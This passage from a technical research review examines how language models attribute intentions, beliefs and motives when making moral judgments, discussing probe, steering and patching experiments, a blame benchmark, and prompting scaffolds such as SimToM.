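| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

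People had a gap of 3.15 points, but that figure comes from only 22 participants who read 20 of the 80 scenarios, so it is a rough guide to whether a model's gap is too large or too small.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the asymmetry. The asymmetry clearly increases in all six models, but the small gaps before fine-tuning are harder to interpret. A pretrained model may rate both kinds of side effect alike because it attributes intentions evenhandedly, or because it has not learned to use a rating scale. Every scenario describes a foreseen side effect, so the study does not show whether these models would have rated a plainly deliberate act higher than a plain accident. If they would not have, their small gaps are not evidence for or against bias.

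To find where the asymmetry arises, the researchers patched activations from a model's pretrained version into its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time, using the same scenario in both. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

Raimondi and colleagues describe this as removing the bias by patching a single layer in the middle or later part of the model. But a layer's activations carry the results of all the layers before it, so replacing them with the pretrained model's activations also discards everything that fine-tuning changed up to that point. The benchmark scores suggest that the patched model lost other effects of fine-tuning along with the bias. After patching, Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%, almost the same as the pretrained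 model's 59.5%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, much closer to the pretrained model's 42.6%.

Whether to remove it depends on what "intentionally" means. If the word ordinarily carries some disapproval, people who apply it to the harm but not to the help may still understand the chairman correctly. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by asking the model whether he knew the effect would happen and whether he wanted it to. If the model gives the same answers for both versions, it has not misread him, whatever it replies about "intentionally".

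### Why a doctor reports a colleague

The chairman says outright that he doesn't care, but two studies from 2026 used a story that leaves the motive open. Dr. Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The reader rates 12 statements about what Dr. Bauer wanted, on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and the intent to harm someone.

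In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two existing samples of 125 and 742 people. Across the four versions, the models' average ratings of Dr. Bauer's moral character correlated closely with people's (0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller sample), but their attributions of motive differed. When Dr. Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, people rated his concern for others about the same (a change of −0.01 points), while the models' ratings of it rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People's ratings of his intent to harm rose by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings showed no consistent change.

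*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) extended the comparison to the open model Gemma 4 12B and to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The table shows how far the models' ratings were above or below people's when Dr. Bauer reported the fraud. Each range covers the three ways of reporting, except that Gemma's range for intent to harm also includes silence.

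| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | within 0.4 of people, but +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 | −1.89 to −0.56 |
| Intent to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 | −2.35 to −0.69 |

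All ten models attributed kinder motives to the whistleblower than people did. But when Dr. Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including concern for others (by 0.85 points).

Three of the Claude models answered without reasoning first, and Opus 5.5 used its low-effort setting, so the figures are for quick answers. Wu received support from an Anthropic research program, and Wu and Shi state that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

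### Comparing the rating with a probe

If the model gives Dr. Bauer a low rating for malice, it may not represent any malice in Dr. Bauer, or it may represent some and give a low rating anyway, perhaps because post-training penalized unkind remarks about people who report fraud. A high rating for duty is ambiguous in the same way.

To separate these possibilities, Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written with all four motives. In one, Tom tells the landlord that his upstairs neighbor keeps a dog. He does it because the lease forbids pets, because he worries about the dog, because he wants the neighbor's larger flat, or because he wants to get the neighbor into trouble after an argument. At the point where Gemma was about to rate Dr. Bauer, the researchers recorded both the probe's reading and the expected rating. They put the two on a common scale:

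index = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the motive − average for the opposite motive)

The averages come from the everyday events. An index of 1 means the reading for Dr. Bauer is as high as for texts that state the motive, and 0 means it is as low as for texts that state the opposite motive. Duty and intent to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. If the rating's index is lower than the probe's, the model reports less of the motive than the probe detects, and if it is higher, the model reports more.

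The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance for the versions in which Dr. Bauer goes to the compliance department or the authorities.

| Motive | Compliance: probe | Compliance: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
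| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the probe's reading and Gemma's rating did not differ significantly. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice in the whistleblower and does not suppress what it represents. For duty and concern for others, the rating was well above the probe's reading. They take this to mean that Gemma attributes more virtue to the whistleblower in its ratings than it represents internally.

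The conclusion about malice is well supported because the probe responded when malice was present. The probe's index rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 after the sentence "Dr Bauer did this because he wanted to harm Dr Schmitt". A sentence that gave him a reason for resentment raised the probe's index by 0.24 and the rating's by 0.20. Slight suppression is still possible, because the rating for intent to harm was slightly below the probe's reading in both versions.

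The other three results are less secure. When a sentence made the two doctors rivals for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. A sentence about Dr. Bauer's patients raised the rating of concern for others by 0.27 and the probe's reading by 0.13. The probes were trained on texts that state a motive, so they may partly miss a motive that the model has inferred. If so, some of the apparent exaggeration of concern could be concern that the probe failed to detect.

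The researchers also point out that Gemma rated Dr. Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people whose texts explicitly said they acted from duty. However, those texts describe matters such as a forbidden dog, and it may be reasonable to see more duty in reporting medical fraud.

To test whether post-training had caused the pattern, Wu and Shi also ran the pretrained version of Gemma. Its average ratings for texts with opposite motives were only about half a point apart, compared with more than two points in the tuned version, so they judged the comparison uninformative. The same weakness could explain part of what Raimondi and colleagues found in their pretrained models.

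### A stated grudge brings malice back

Rating scales can introduce the idea of malice to the model, so Wu and Shi tested whether Gemma would mention it unprompted. They used a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained his behavior in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the story's four versions. A Claude model then sorted all the answers by motive without being told whether a person or Gemma had written them.

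Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's completions. When an added sentence gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair instead, it was between 0% and 7%, so the rise was due to the grudge and not just to the longer story.

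People could name several motives, while the researchers kept only Gemma's first sentence, and this may explain part of the difference between people's answers and Gemma's. It cannot explain the effect of the grudge, since Gemma's answers had the same format throughout. The results for duty are much less stable. The armchair sentence raised the share of completions that mentioned duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan reports internally, but cut it from 25% to 2% when he goes to the newspaper. A tester who tried only one wording could have concluded either that Gemma underrates duty or that it doesn't, depending on the wording.

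### Steering toward the human ratings

Wu and Shi then steered Gemma to see whether its ratings would move to the human level. At one layer, they changed the activations h just before the answer:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the average activation for texts that state a motive, μ₂ is the average for texts that state its opposite, and α sets the strength of the push. For duty and concern for others, the researchers pushed the activations in the reverse direction because Gemma's ratings were already too high.

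Without steering, Gemma's ratings were on average 0.70 points below people's for intent to harm and 0.89 points below for self-interest. Steering toward intent to harm at a strength of 0.88 eliminated the gap in intent to harm and reduced the gap in self-interest to 0.06 points. Steering toward self-interest also corrected both.

Gemma's rating of duty responded differently. It was 0.37 points too high, and a push of 0.8 reduced the error only to 0.26. The rating then dropped steeply and matched people's at a push of 0.90, but by then Gemma rated concern for others 0.81 points too low. No single push reproduced all four human ratings.

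Pushing Gemma toward intent to harm had a less specific effect than the success with malice suggests. It also raised Gemma's rating of Dr. Bauer's concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points above people's. If the push had made Gemma treat him as malicious, that rating should have fallen, as it did when the story gave him a grudge. The push may therefore have worked partly by making Gemma more likely to agree with statements about him in general. Adding a reason for malice to the story gives better evidence of how Gemma normally infers malice.

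### What a charitable reading does to blame

In the whistleblower story, judging Dr. Bauer's intent charitably has little effect on the overall verdict. Wu and Dreher found that people who rated his intent to harm one point higher rated his character only about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and the version of the story. The five models rated his intent to harm about one point too low on average. If they weighed intent as people do, this error would raise his character rating by roughly 0.15 points, too little to notice in a comparison of verdicts. The link between intent to harm and character was even weaker in four of the five models, but their ratings bunched near the ends of the scale, which can make such a link look weaker than it is.

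The cost should be higher when an act is wrong only because of the motive, as in a failed attempt to hurt someone. Take model A from the invented examples above, which gives a blame rating of 1.5 to a neutral act, 3.0 to an accident, 5.5 to an attempted harm and 6.5 to an intended one. Suppose the stories only hint at the bad intention, and the model misses half of the hints. It then rates half of the attempts as neutral acts and half of the intended harms as accidents, so its averages fall to 3.5 and 4.75:

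intent effect = ½[(3.5 − 1.5) + (4.75 − 3.0)] ≈ 1.9

That is half of the original 3.75, even though the model gives intention the same weight as before. A tester who looked only at verdicts would conclude that the model gives too little weight to intention. Stating the intention outright, as in SCALPEL, would restore the full effect.

Models may infer good motives from good acts and bad intentions from bad ones. This would explain why they are charitable toward a whistleblower but, in the Knobe effect, harsher toward people who cause harm. Gemma's negative judgment of the silent doctor fits this explanation, but the studies used different models and questions, and nobody has tested the idea directly. A test would need harmful acts whose motives are left open, such as Tomas's silence about the ladder.

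Models also attribute motives when users haven't asked about them. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated requests to settle everyday quarrels. The replies included remarks such as "They didn't mean to hurt you". The researchers counted words such as "think" and "know" but did not check whether the models were right about anyone's feelings, so the study cannot show whether the remarks were too charitable. A user who believes such a remark may forgive someone who did intend to hurt them.

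### Whether people are the right standard

Human ratings are the right standard for a model meant to simulate participants in a psychology study, and none of the ten models matched them. A model meant to judge a real doctor should instead identify his actual motive, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers for their ratings to be a reliable guide to it. Dr. Bauer is fictional, so no fact about his motives could show whether people or models judged them more accurately.

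Free-text answers make this harder to settle. If one whistleblower in ten acts out of spite, the best single guess about any of them is still that he does not, so a model that never mentions spite could be guessing well. It would be wrong only if it also treated spite as impossible. A tester should therefore ask how likely each motive is, and check the answers against cases where independent evidence, such as private messages from the time, reveals what the person wanted. Spite should turn out to be the motive in about one in ten of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 10%.

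## Testing whether the verdict depends on the mental state

A model could identify Grace's belief correctly and judge her much as people do without the belief influencing its verdict, because it could have learned the two tasks separately. The table lists four kinds of evidence that a verdict depends on a belief, from weakest to strongest, each with its most likely alternative explanation.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain it |
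|---|---|---|
| Models that do better on belief tests also judge more like people | The two abilities go together | General ability improves both |
| One model's verdicts go wrong on the stories where it gets the belief wrong | The two go together story by story | Hard or confusing wording causes both errors |
| Changing only the character's belief in the story changes the verdict | The description of the belief affects the verdict | The model has learned a verdict for phrases such as "by accident" |
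| Changing the model's internal representation of the belief changes the verdict | Something in those activations affects the verdict | The same activations represent something else too, such as the answer itself |

Comparing scores or errors can only show that beliefs and verdicts are correlated. To show that the belief affects the verdict, a tester has to change the belief, either in the story or inside the model.

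### Comparing models

Larger models tend to be better at most things, so models that track beliefs well will probably also judge more like people. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy on belief questions rises with size. In October 2026, Yu, Kong and colleagues published a benchmark of judgments about responsibility and blame in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. Among the 23 open models they tested, size statistically accounts for 77% of the variation in agreement with human experts.

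That is a correlation of √0.766, or about 0.88, between size and agreement. Suppose the same models' belief scores correlate with size at 0.80. If size were the only connection between belief scores and agreement, those two would still correlate at 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.70. A tester can allow for this by calculating a *partial correlation*:

partial correlation = (r_bv − r_bs × r_vs) / √[(1 − r_bs²)(1 − r_vs²)]

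Here b is the belief score, v is agreement on verdicts, s is size, and each r is the correlation between two of them. The partial correlation would be zero if belief scores and agreement on verdicts correlated at 0.70, and about 0.34 if they correlated at 0.80.

Controlling for model size is not enough, because models of similar size also differ in ability. Qwen2-7B agreed with the experts on 37.8% of questions about responsibility, Qwen2.5-7B on 42.3% and Qwen3-8B on 48.4%. A better control would be an equally hard test that has nothing to do with minds, such as the photograph task that Bloom and German discuss. Even then, comparing models could not show that any particular model bases its verdicts on beliefs.

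### Comparing errors on the same stories

A tester can learn more by asking one model two questions about every story, in separate sessions: what the character believed, and how much blame she deserves. These are invented results for 200 stories:

| | Verdict agrees with people | Verdict disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Belief answer right | 128 | 32 |
| Belief answer wrong | 12 | 28 |

The model's verdict agrees with people's in 80% of the stories where it got the belief right and in 30% of those where it got the belief wrong. If agreement were unrelated to getting the belief right, both figures would be about 70%, the model's overall rate of agreement.

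However, a long or badly written story could cause a model to get both the belief question and the verdict wrong. The tester can check for this by adding a factual question about as hard as the belief question. If errors about the facts predict bad verdicts equally well, the model may just have trouble following some of the stories. The tester can also check whether the verdicts are wrong in the direction that the errors about mental states predict, a pattern that general confusion would not produce. A model that wrongly answers that Grace knew about the poison should judge her too harshly, and one that misses a poisoner's intent should be too lenient.

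The comparison needs many separate stories. Wu and Dreher caution that their correlations between models and people are imprecise because each is based on only four averages, one for each version of the whistleblower story. The range of plausible correlations for concern for others covers most of the possible values.

No published study seems to have measured false-belief accuracy and moral verdicts on the same stories. SimpleToM comes closest, since Gu and colleagues found models that correctly identified Mary as unaware of the mold but still judged her purchase unreasonable. But SimpleToM has no true-belief controls, and its last question is about reasonableness, not blame. Fränken and colleagues asked two models about intention and permissibility in the same scenarios, which is related but doesn't test whether a mistake about belief leads to a mistaken verdict. A tester could fill this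 gap fairly easily by adding a harm and a question about blame to stories like Kosinski's, which already have true-belief controls.

### Changing only what the character believes

The four-version design changes Grace's belief and keeps the rest of the story the same. Since the tester decides which version the model sees, a difference between the verdicts must come from the words that changed, not from one story being harder than another.

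Those words may affect the verdict through a shortcut, if the model has learned to associate "by accident" with little blame and "knew" with a lot. Wording can have such effects, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found with self-critical language.

One way to rule this out is to keep all the words and change only whom they describe. Suppose a guard is standing by the coffee machine:

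- Grace thought the powder was sugar, and the guard knew it was poison.
- The guard thought the powder was sugar, and Grace knew it was poison.

A model that reacts to the words "thought" and "knew" should judge Grace about the same in both versions, while one that uses Grace's belief should blame her far more in the second. The tester should also swap the order of the two clauses, in case the model uses only the one nearest the question. Another control leaves out words for mental states. For example, Grace could read the label in one version and find it torn off in another. The model would then have to infer her belief as well as use it.

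Success on these versions would be good evidence that the model's verdict depends on who believed what. It would not show how the model gets from those beliefs to the verdict, or whether its verdict would also depend on beliefs in a different kind of story.

### The artillery exercise

Yu and colleagues studied how well models judge blame and what inside the models affects the judgment. Their benchmark contains 7,639 questions, each about how much one person in a story should be held responsible or blamed for a bad outcome. The possible answers are "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Responsibility is how accountable someone is for the outcome, while blame also depends on whether an excuse or justification makes criticism undeserved.

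In one story, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader and the soldier below him both know, but the platoon leader orders a strike on building A, and it injures the workers. To judge all three, a model has to keep track of who knew about the workers, who had a choice and who was following orders.

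About five-eighths of the questions come from stories like this, which the researchers built from 11 templates covering eight types of event, including traffic accidents, food allergies and drownings. The other questions are based on forum posts about everyday conflicts, which language models rewrote and checked. Every story has an English and a Chinese version.

Each person in a story also has labels for five dimensions that psychologists use to explain blame. The last two columns show how the definitions apply to Grace.

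| Dimension | What it asks | Grace's accident | Grace's murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the person perform the action deliberately? | yes | yes |
| Voluntariness | Was the person free from coercion, orders or strong pressure? | yes | yes |
| Foreknowledge | Did the person know, or should they have foreseen, that this could happen? | no, unless she should have checked | yes |
| Controllability | Did the person have the practical ability to prevent it? | yes | yes |
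| Obligation | Did the person have a duty to prevent it? | yes | yes |

Here, unlike elsewhere in this report, "intention" refers to the action rather than the harm. Grace deliberately puts the powder in the cup whether or not she knows what it is. Of the five dimensions, only foreknowledge separates her accident from a murder, and it combines what she believed with what she ought to have known. A model's response to foreknowledge is therefore the most relevant result for testing whether its verdicts depend on the agent's beliefs.

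### How well the models agreed with the experts

Two social psychologists independently decided which answers were right, without seeing the dimension labels. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues removed the other 1,161. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

The researchers tested 32 models with four prompts each and compared them with simpler methods. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the experts', averaged across the four prompts for the language models. The simpler methods used a sample of the questions.

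| Model or method | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Step-3.7-flash | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 33.2% |
| Always give the most common answer | 40.9% | 31% |
| Count words about knowledge, accidents, coercion and so on | 21.5% | 27% |
| Apply a fixed rule to the correct labels for the five dimensions | 33.5% | 46.9% |
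| Text classifier trained on the experts' answers | 43.5% | 31.6% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest overall agreement, at 58.0%, though GPT-5-mini did slightly better on responsibility alone, at 56.9%. Across all 32 models, agreement averaged 43.1% for responsibility and 39.8% for blame. On responsibility, a typical model therefore barely beat always giving the most common answer.

Because exact agreement is a demanding measure on a four-point scale, Yu and colleagues also checked whether models ranked the people in a story in the same order as the experts, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Grok-4.3 averaged 0.70 on blame. Across all the models, ranking was better for blame (0.40) than for responsibility (0.35), although exact agreement was worse for blame. Many models could tell who deserved more blame without choosing the same level as the experts.

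Counting words did badly, which is some evidence against the crudest version of the "by accident" shortcut, but a model can learn subtler patterns than a list of keywords. On blame in the rewritten forum posts, the trained text classifier agreed with the experts about 63% of the time, more often than any language model. Its score may be inflated, because the researchers split the questions at random, so a story tested in one language could have been in the training data in the other. Still, the score shows that high agreement doesn't require anything like an assessment of the five dimensions.

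Some models did much worse when the person neither knew nor should have foreseen the outcome. GPT-5-mini agreed with the experts on blame in only 35.5% of these cases, compared with 59.9% of the others. A model that overlooked the person's ignorance would produce such a gap. Grok-4.3 had almost no gap, at 59.1% and 60.9%. As Yu and colleagues point out, the two groups of questions also differ in other ways, such as the events they describe, so the gap cannot show what caused GPT-5-mini's errors.

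The experts' instructions limit what agreement can show. The experts were told to consider whether a person acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, so their answers were likely to follow the theory behind the benchmark. The judgments of two psychologists following those instructions don't show how ordinary people, or people in different cultures, would judge the general. Dropping the questions they disagreed on also removed some of the hardest cases, perhaps including those where it is unclear what someone should have known.

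### Training probes on unfamiliar events

Yu and colleagues studied what affects the judgments of five small models: two Llama models (3.1-8B and 3.2-1B), two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B), and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Each model reasoned in writing and then answered. The researchers recorded its activations just before it wrote the answer and trained a probe for each dimension.

A probe can succeed by recognizing the kind of story instead of the mental state. If most people in the training stories about artillery lacked foreknowledge, for example, the probe might learn to associate any mention of shells with a lack of foreknowledge. The researchers therefore trained each probe on seven of the eight types of event and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for every type. A foreknowledge probe tested on artillery strikes would have been trained on other events, such as traffic accidents and food allergies.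 For the forum posts, they used ten random splits instead.

They scored each probe by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on questions where the dimension was present and its accuracy on questions where the dimension was absent. Intention is present in 71% of the questions, so a probe that always answered "present" would have an ordinary accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

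Probes identified intention and obligation most accurately, with balanced accuracy approaching 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder to identify, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%, so the results were not a by-product of the training method. In the three larger models, the probes also outperformed a classifier that used only short strings of letters from the story across most layers. That advantage was less consistent in the two smallest models, so their probes could be partly detecting surface wording.

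The dimensions were already readable at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Average balanced accuracy was 73.8% at that point and 71.1% just before the answer.

### Pushing a judgment up or down

A probe's weights also give a direction along which to steer the model. The trouble is that the five dimensions overlap. People who act freely often have the ability to prevent the harm as well, so pushing toward one dimension might also push toward another. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the part of each probe's weights that the other probes' weights could reproduce:

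v = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw

Here w is the list of weights for one dimension, W contains the weights for the others, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. They then scaled v to a length of 1. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and the weights were (3, 4) for foreknowledge and (1, 0) for intention. Ignoring γ, subtracting the overlap would leave (0, 4) for foreknowledge, which scales to (0, 1). Pushing the activations in that direction would not change the intention probe's reading.

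This removes the overlap between the probes, but the dimensions could still be connected inside the model in ways the probes do not detect.

The researchers then changed the activations h at one layer, just before the answer:

h′ = h + ηαv

The strength α was 8 in the main experiment, and η was +1 to strengthen a dimension or −1 to weaken it. The model then wrote one token, and the researchers took the most probable of the four answers. Strengthening any dimension should increase responsibility and blame, and weakening it should reduce them. An answer that started at "low" or "medium" had to rise when the dimension was strengthened and fall when it was weakened. An answer of "no" could only rise, so the researchers only strengthened the dimension, and for "high" they only weakened it.

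The result also had to beat two control pushes of the same size, one in a random direction and one in a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label control shows what the procedure would produce without real information about the dimension. A dimension passed at a given layer only if the answers to significantly more than half of the questions moved as predicted, compared with the original answer and with each control (p < 0.01 for each comparison). With 100 questions, for example, each comparison would need at least 63 successes.

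Intention and obligation passed for both responsibility and blame in all five models, at layers 60% and 80% of the way through. The results for the other dimensions were mixed:

- Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models.
- Voluntariness passed in all five models, though only at some layers.
- Controllability passed least often, at isolated layers.

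The pushes worked best in the middle and later layers. Five dimensions, five models and two judgments make 50 combinations at each depth. At 60% of the way through the layers, 33 of the 50 passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer.

This is some of the most direct evidence so far that representations of the dimensions can affect a model's moral judgments. The evidence is weaker for beliefs. Intention and obligation passed the test, but intention as the benchmark defines it does not distinguish an innocent Grace from a murderous one. Foreknowledge does, but in the Qwen models it did not reliably affect blame, the judgment that ignorance should affect most. A failed test does not prove that a model ignores foreknowledge, especially when passing requires the judgment to shift on more than half of the questions.

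### A push just before the answer

Yu and colleagues changed the activations after the model had finished its written reasoning. The model might have written that the general did not know about the workers and then, after the change, still given him high blame. The experiment shows that the direction can change the last step, but not that the model's original judgment depended on that direction.

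A successful push does not by itself show that a model judges people by the dimension in question. In Llama-3.2-1B, intention and obligation passed the test for blame, yet the model's ordinary blame rankings were almost uncorrelated with the experts' (0.009). DeepSeek-R1-1.5B also passed, with a correlation of 0.046.

One possible explanation is that the direction partly represents the answer. The researchers trained the probes at the point where the model was about to write "low" or "high", and people who act deliberately or neglect a duty usually deserve more blame. A probe for intention could have learned to detect an upcoming severe answer, in which case pushing along its direction would increase blame directly. The random and shuffled-label directions can't rule this out, because they have no systematic connection with the answer.

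*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, includes steering along the "decision direction", the direction along which the model's own answers vary. This would be a useful comparison in a study of blame. A tester could also remove the decision direction from the foreknowledge direction before steering, or train the probe only on stories where the model gave the same answer.

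Yu and colleagues also tried steering the models earlier, at the end of the prompt, and then let them reason and answer as usual. Some effects remained in several models, particularly the Llama family, which makes it less likely that the directions only affected the choice of the final word. But the effects were uneven across dimensions and layers.

A direction can also represent something broader than the belief. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in 14 open models. A component that changes a moral answer could be responding to moral content, to judgments about rules of any kind, including etiquette, or to a cue word. The same controls for these alternatives would be useful in tests of belief directions. If pushing a model toward foreknowledge also makes it say that a rude guest broke more rules of etiquette, the push is probably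 making the model more critical in general.

Yu and colleagues left out the most obvious control, which is to ask the models what the general knew. If a push changed how much a model blamed him because it changed what the model thought he knew, it should also change the model's answer to "Did he know about the workers?" It should not change the answers about which building the strike hit or how badly it injured the workers.

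### When a push has no effect

Failed interventions are hard to interpret because a representation can affect a verdict even if the researcher has not found the right way to change the representation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe very accurately detected a model's commitment to an action, but steering along the chosen direction produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random steering. The paper warns against concluding that the representation plays no part, since the experiments covered only certain layers and directions, and nobody knew of a direction that would work in that model.

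The result can depend on which direction is used, so a tester who tries only one method of finding it could miss a real effect. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied whether models act on what the sender of a message wants. A direction computed by subtracting average activations at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, did not change the behavior, but a direction taken from the probe's own weights at layer 30 did. Wu and Shi found the opposite for motives, where the difference in averages worked and the probe's direction was unusable.

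Researchers can also remove a representation. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a method borrowed from brain imaging. The method compares a model's activations on ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories, selects the units whose activations differ between the two sets, sets those units to zero, and tests the model again. The photograph stories help exclude units that respond to any outdated description of the world.

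*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models' theory of mind is functionally integrated with their interpretation of remarks, including ironic ones. To look for a similar connection with moral judgment, a tester could set the selected units to zero and give the model all four versions of Grace's story. If her belief normally affects the verdict through those units, the model should become harsher about her accident and more lenient about her attempt. People also became more lenient about attempts after magnetic stimulation. The intent effect would shrink, while the outcome effect would stay about the same or grow. If both effects shrank, zeroing the units probably damaged the model's judgment more generally.

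## Prompting the model to take a perspective before it judges

Changing a model's activations requires access to its internals, but anyone can change the prompt. A *mental-state scaffold* is a prompt or procedure that makes the model set out what a character knows or intends before answering. A scaffold that improves a model's judgment is useful, and it can also help explain the original mistake, because a model that succeeds after a small hint probably already had some of the ability.

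A longer version of Grace's story shows how the scaffolds work. Grace fills a jar in the office kitchen with sugar and leaves. While she is away, Ben replaces the sugar with a white poison. Grace comes back and puts a spoonful from the jar in her friend's coffee, and the friend dies. The model has to say what Grace thinks is in the jar, or how much blame she deserves. The researchers who developed these scaffolds used their own stories, most of them without a moral question.

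### Written steps and worked examples

The simplest scaffold adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. This lets the model write out that Grace was away when Ben refilled the jar, even though the added sentence doesn't mention her mind. A *few-shot prompt* instead puts solved examples before the question. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) used two. In one, Anne leaves lasagna in a blue dish, and Ian eats it and fills the dish with spaghetti. The example explains that Anne doesn't know about the spaghetti because she wasn't there. A model can imitate that explanation when it answers the question about Grace and the jar.

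The study tested four OpenAI models on 16 stories about people's beliefs, 20 times each. GPT-4 was right about 79% of the time without help, 89% with the step-by-step instruction, and 100% with the instruction and both examples. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from about 50% to 91% with the instruction and both examples. Davinci-2, the only one of the four that OpenAI had not trained with human feedback, did not benefit. People scored 87%, but they had only 18 seconds to read each story and then answered on a new screen.

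These results are dated, and they are weaker evidence about theory of mind than the totals suggest. GPT-3.5-turbo started low mainly because it often replied that the story did not give enough information, so the examples may have just taught it to commit to an answer. Both examples also describe people who missed a change, so a model could have learned from them to assume ignorance. The control stories could not reveal this, because they were about things such as an outdated photocopy, not about characters who knew the facts.

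### Removing what Grace does not know

A model given the whole story has read that the jar contains poison. *SimToM* removes that information before the model answers. The name refers to simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events Grace knows about. The model should list that she filled the jar with sugar, went out, came back and used it. The second prompt contains only this list and the question. Because the list leaves out Ben and the poison, the natural answer is "sugar".

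They tested SimToM on BigToM, the benchmark that includes the story about Noor's milk. Half of their questions involved a false belief and half a true one. They reported accuracy on the false-belief questions and on all questions together, so the true-belief figures below are calculated from those two.

| Model | False beliefs, question alone | False beliefs, SimToM | True beliefs, question alone | True beliefs, SimToM |
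|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.3% | 61.8% | 61.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 70.5% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

GPT-3.5 improved greatly on false beliefs without getting worse on true ones. Llama 2 7B gained 23 points on false beliefs but lost about 16 on true ones, perhaps because its lists left out events the character had seen.

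On ToMi's false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5% to 87.8%, while the step-by-step instruction raised it to 74.3%. SimToM also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, from 67.3% to 81.0%, but the step-by-step instruction lowered it to 34.0%.

Further experiments with GPT-3.5 suggest that the gain came from hiding the rest of the story. When Wilf and colleagues combined both steps in a single prompt, which left the whole story visible, accuracy on the same questions was only 58.8%. When they kept two prompts but asked for general reasoning in the first, accuracy was 31.8%. It reached 96% when people, rather than the model, listed what the character knew.

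Filtering works less well when a reader has to add something to the story. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday texts. GPT-3.5 usefully inferred in one case that someone who had not answered a message might be busy with schoolwork, but in another it based the character's perspective on a premise it had made up.

SimToM also removes facts needed for a moral verdict. Without Ben and the poison in the story, the model has no basis for concluding that Grace killed anyone, or for judging whether she should have checked the jar. A tester could use SimToM to find out which belief the model attributes to Grace, then ask about blame using the full story.

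### Keeping a record for each person

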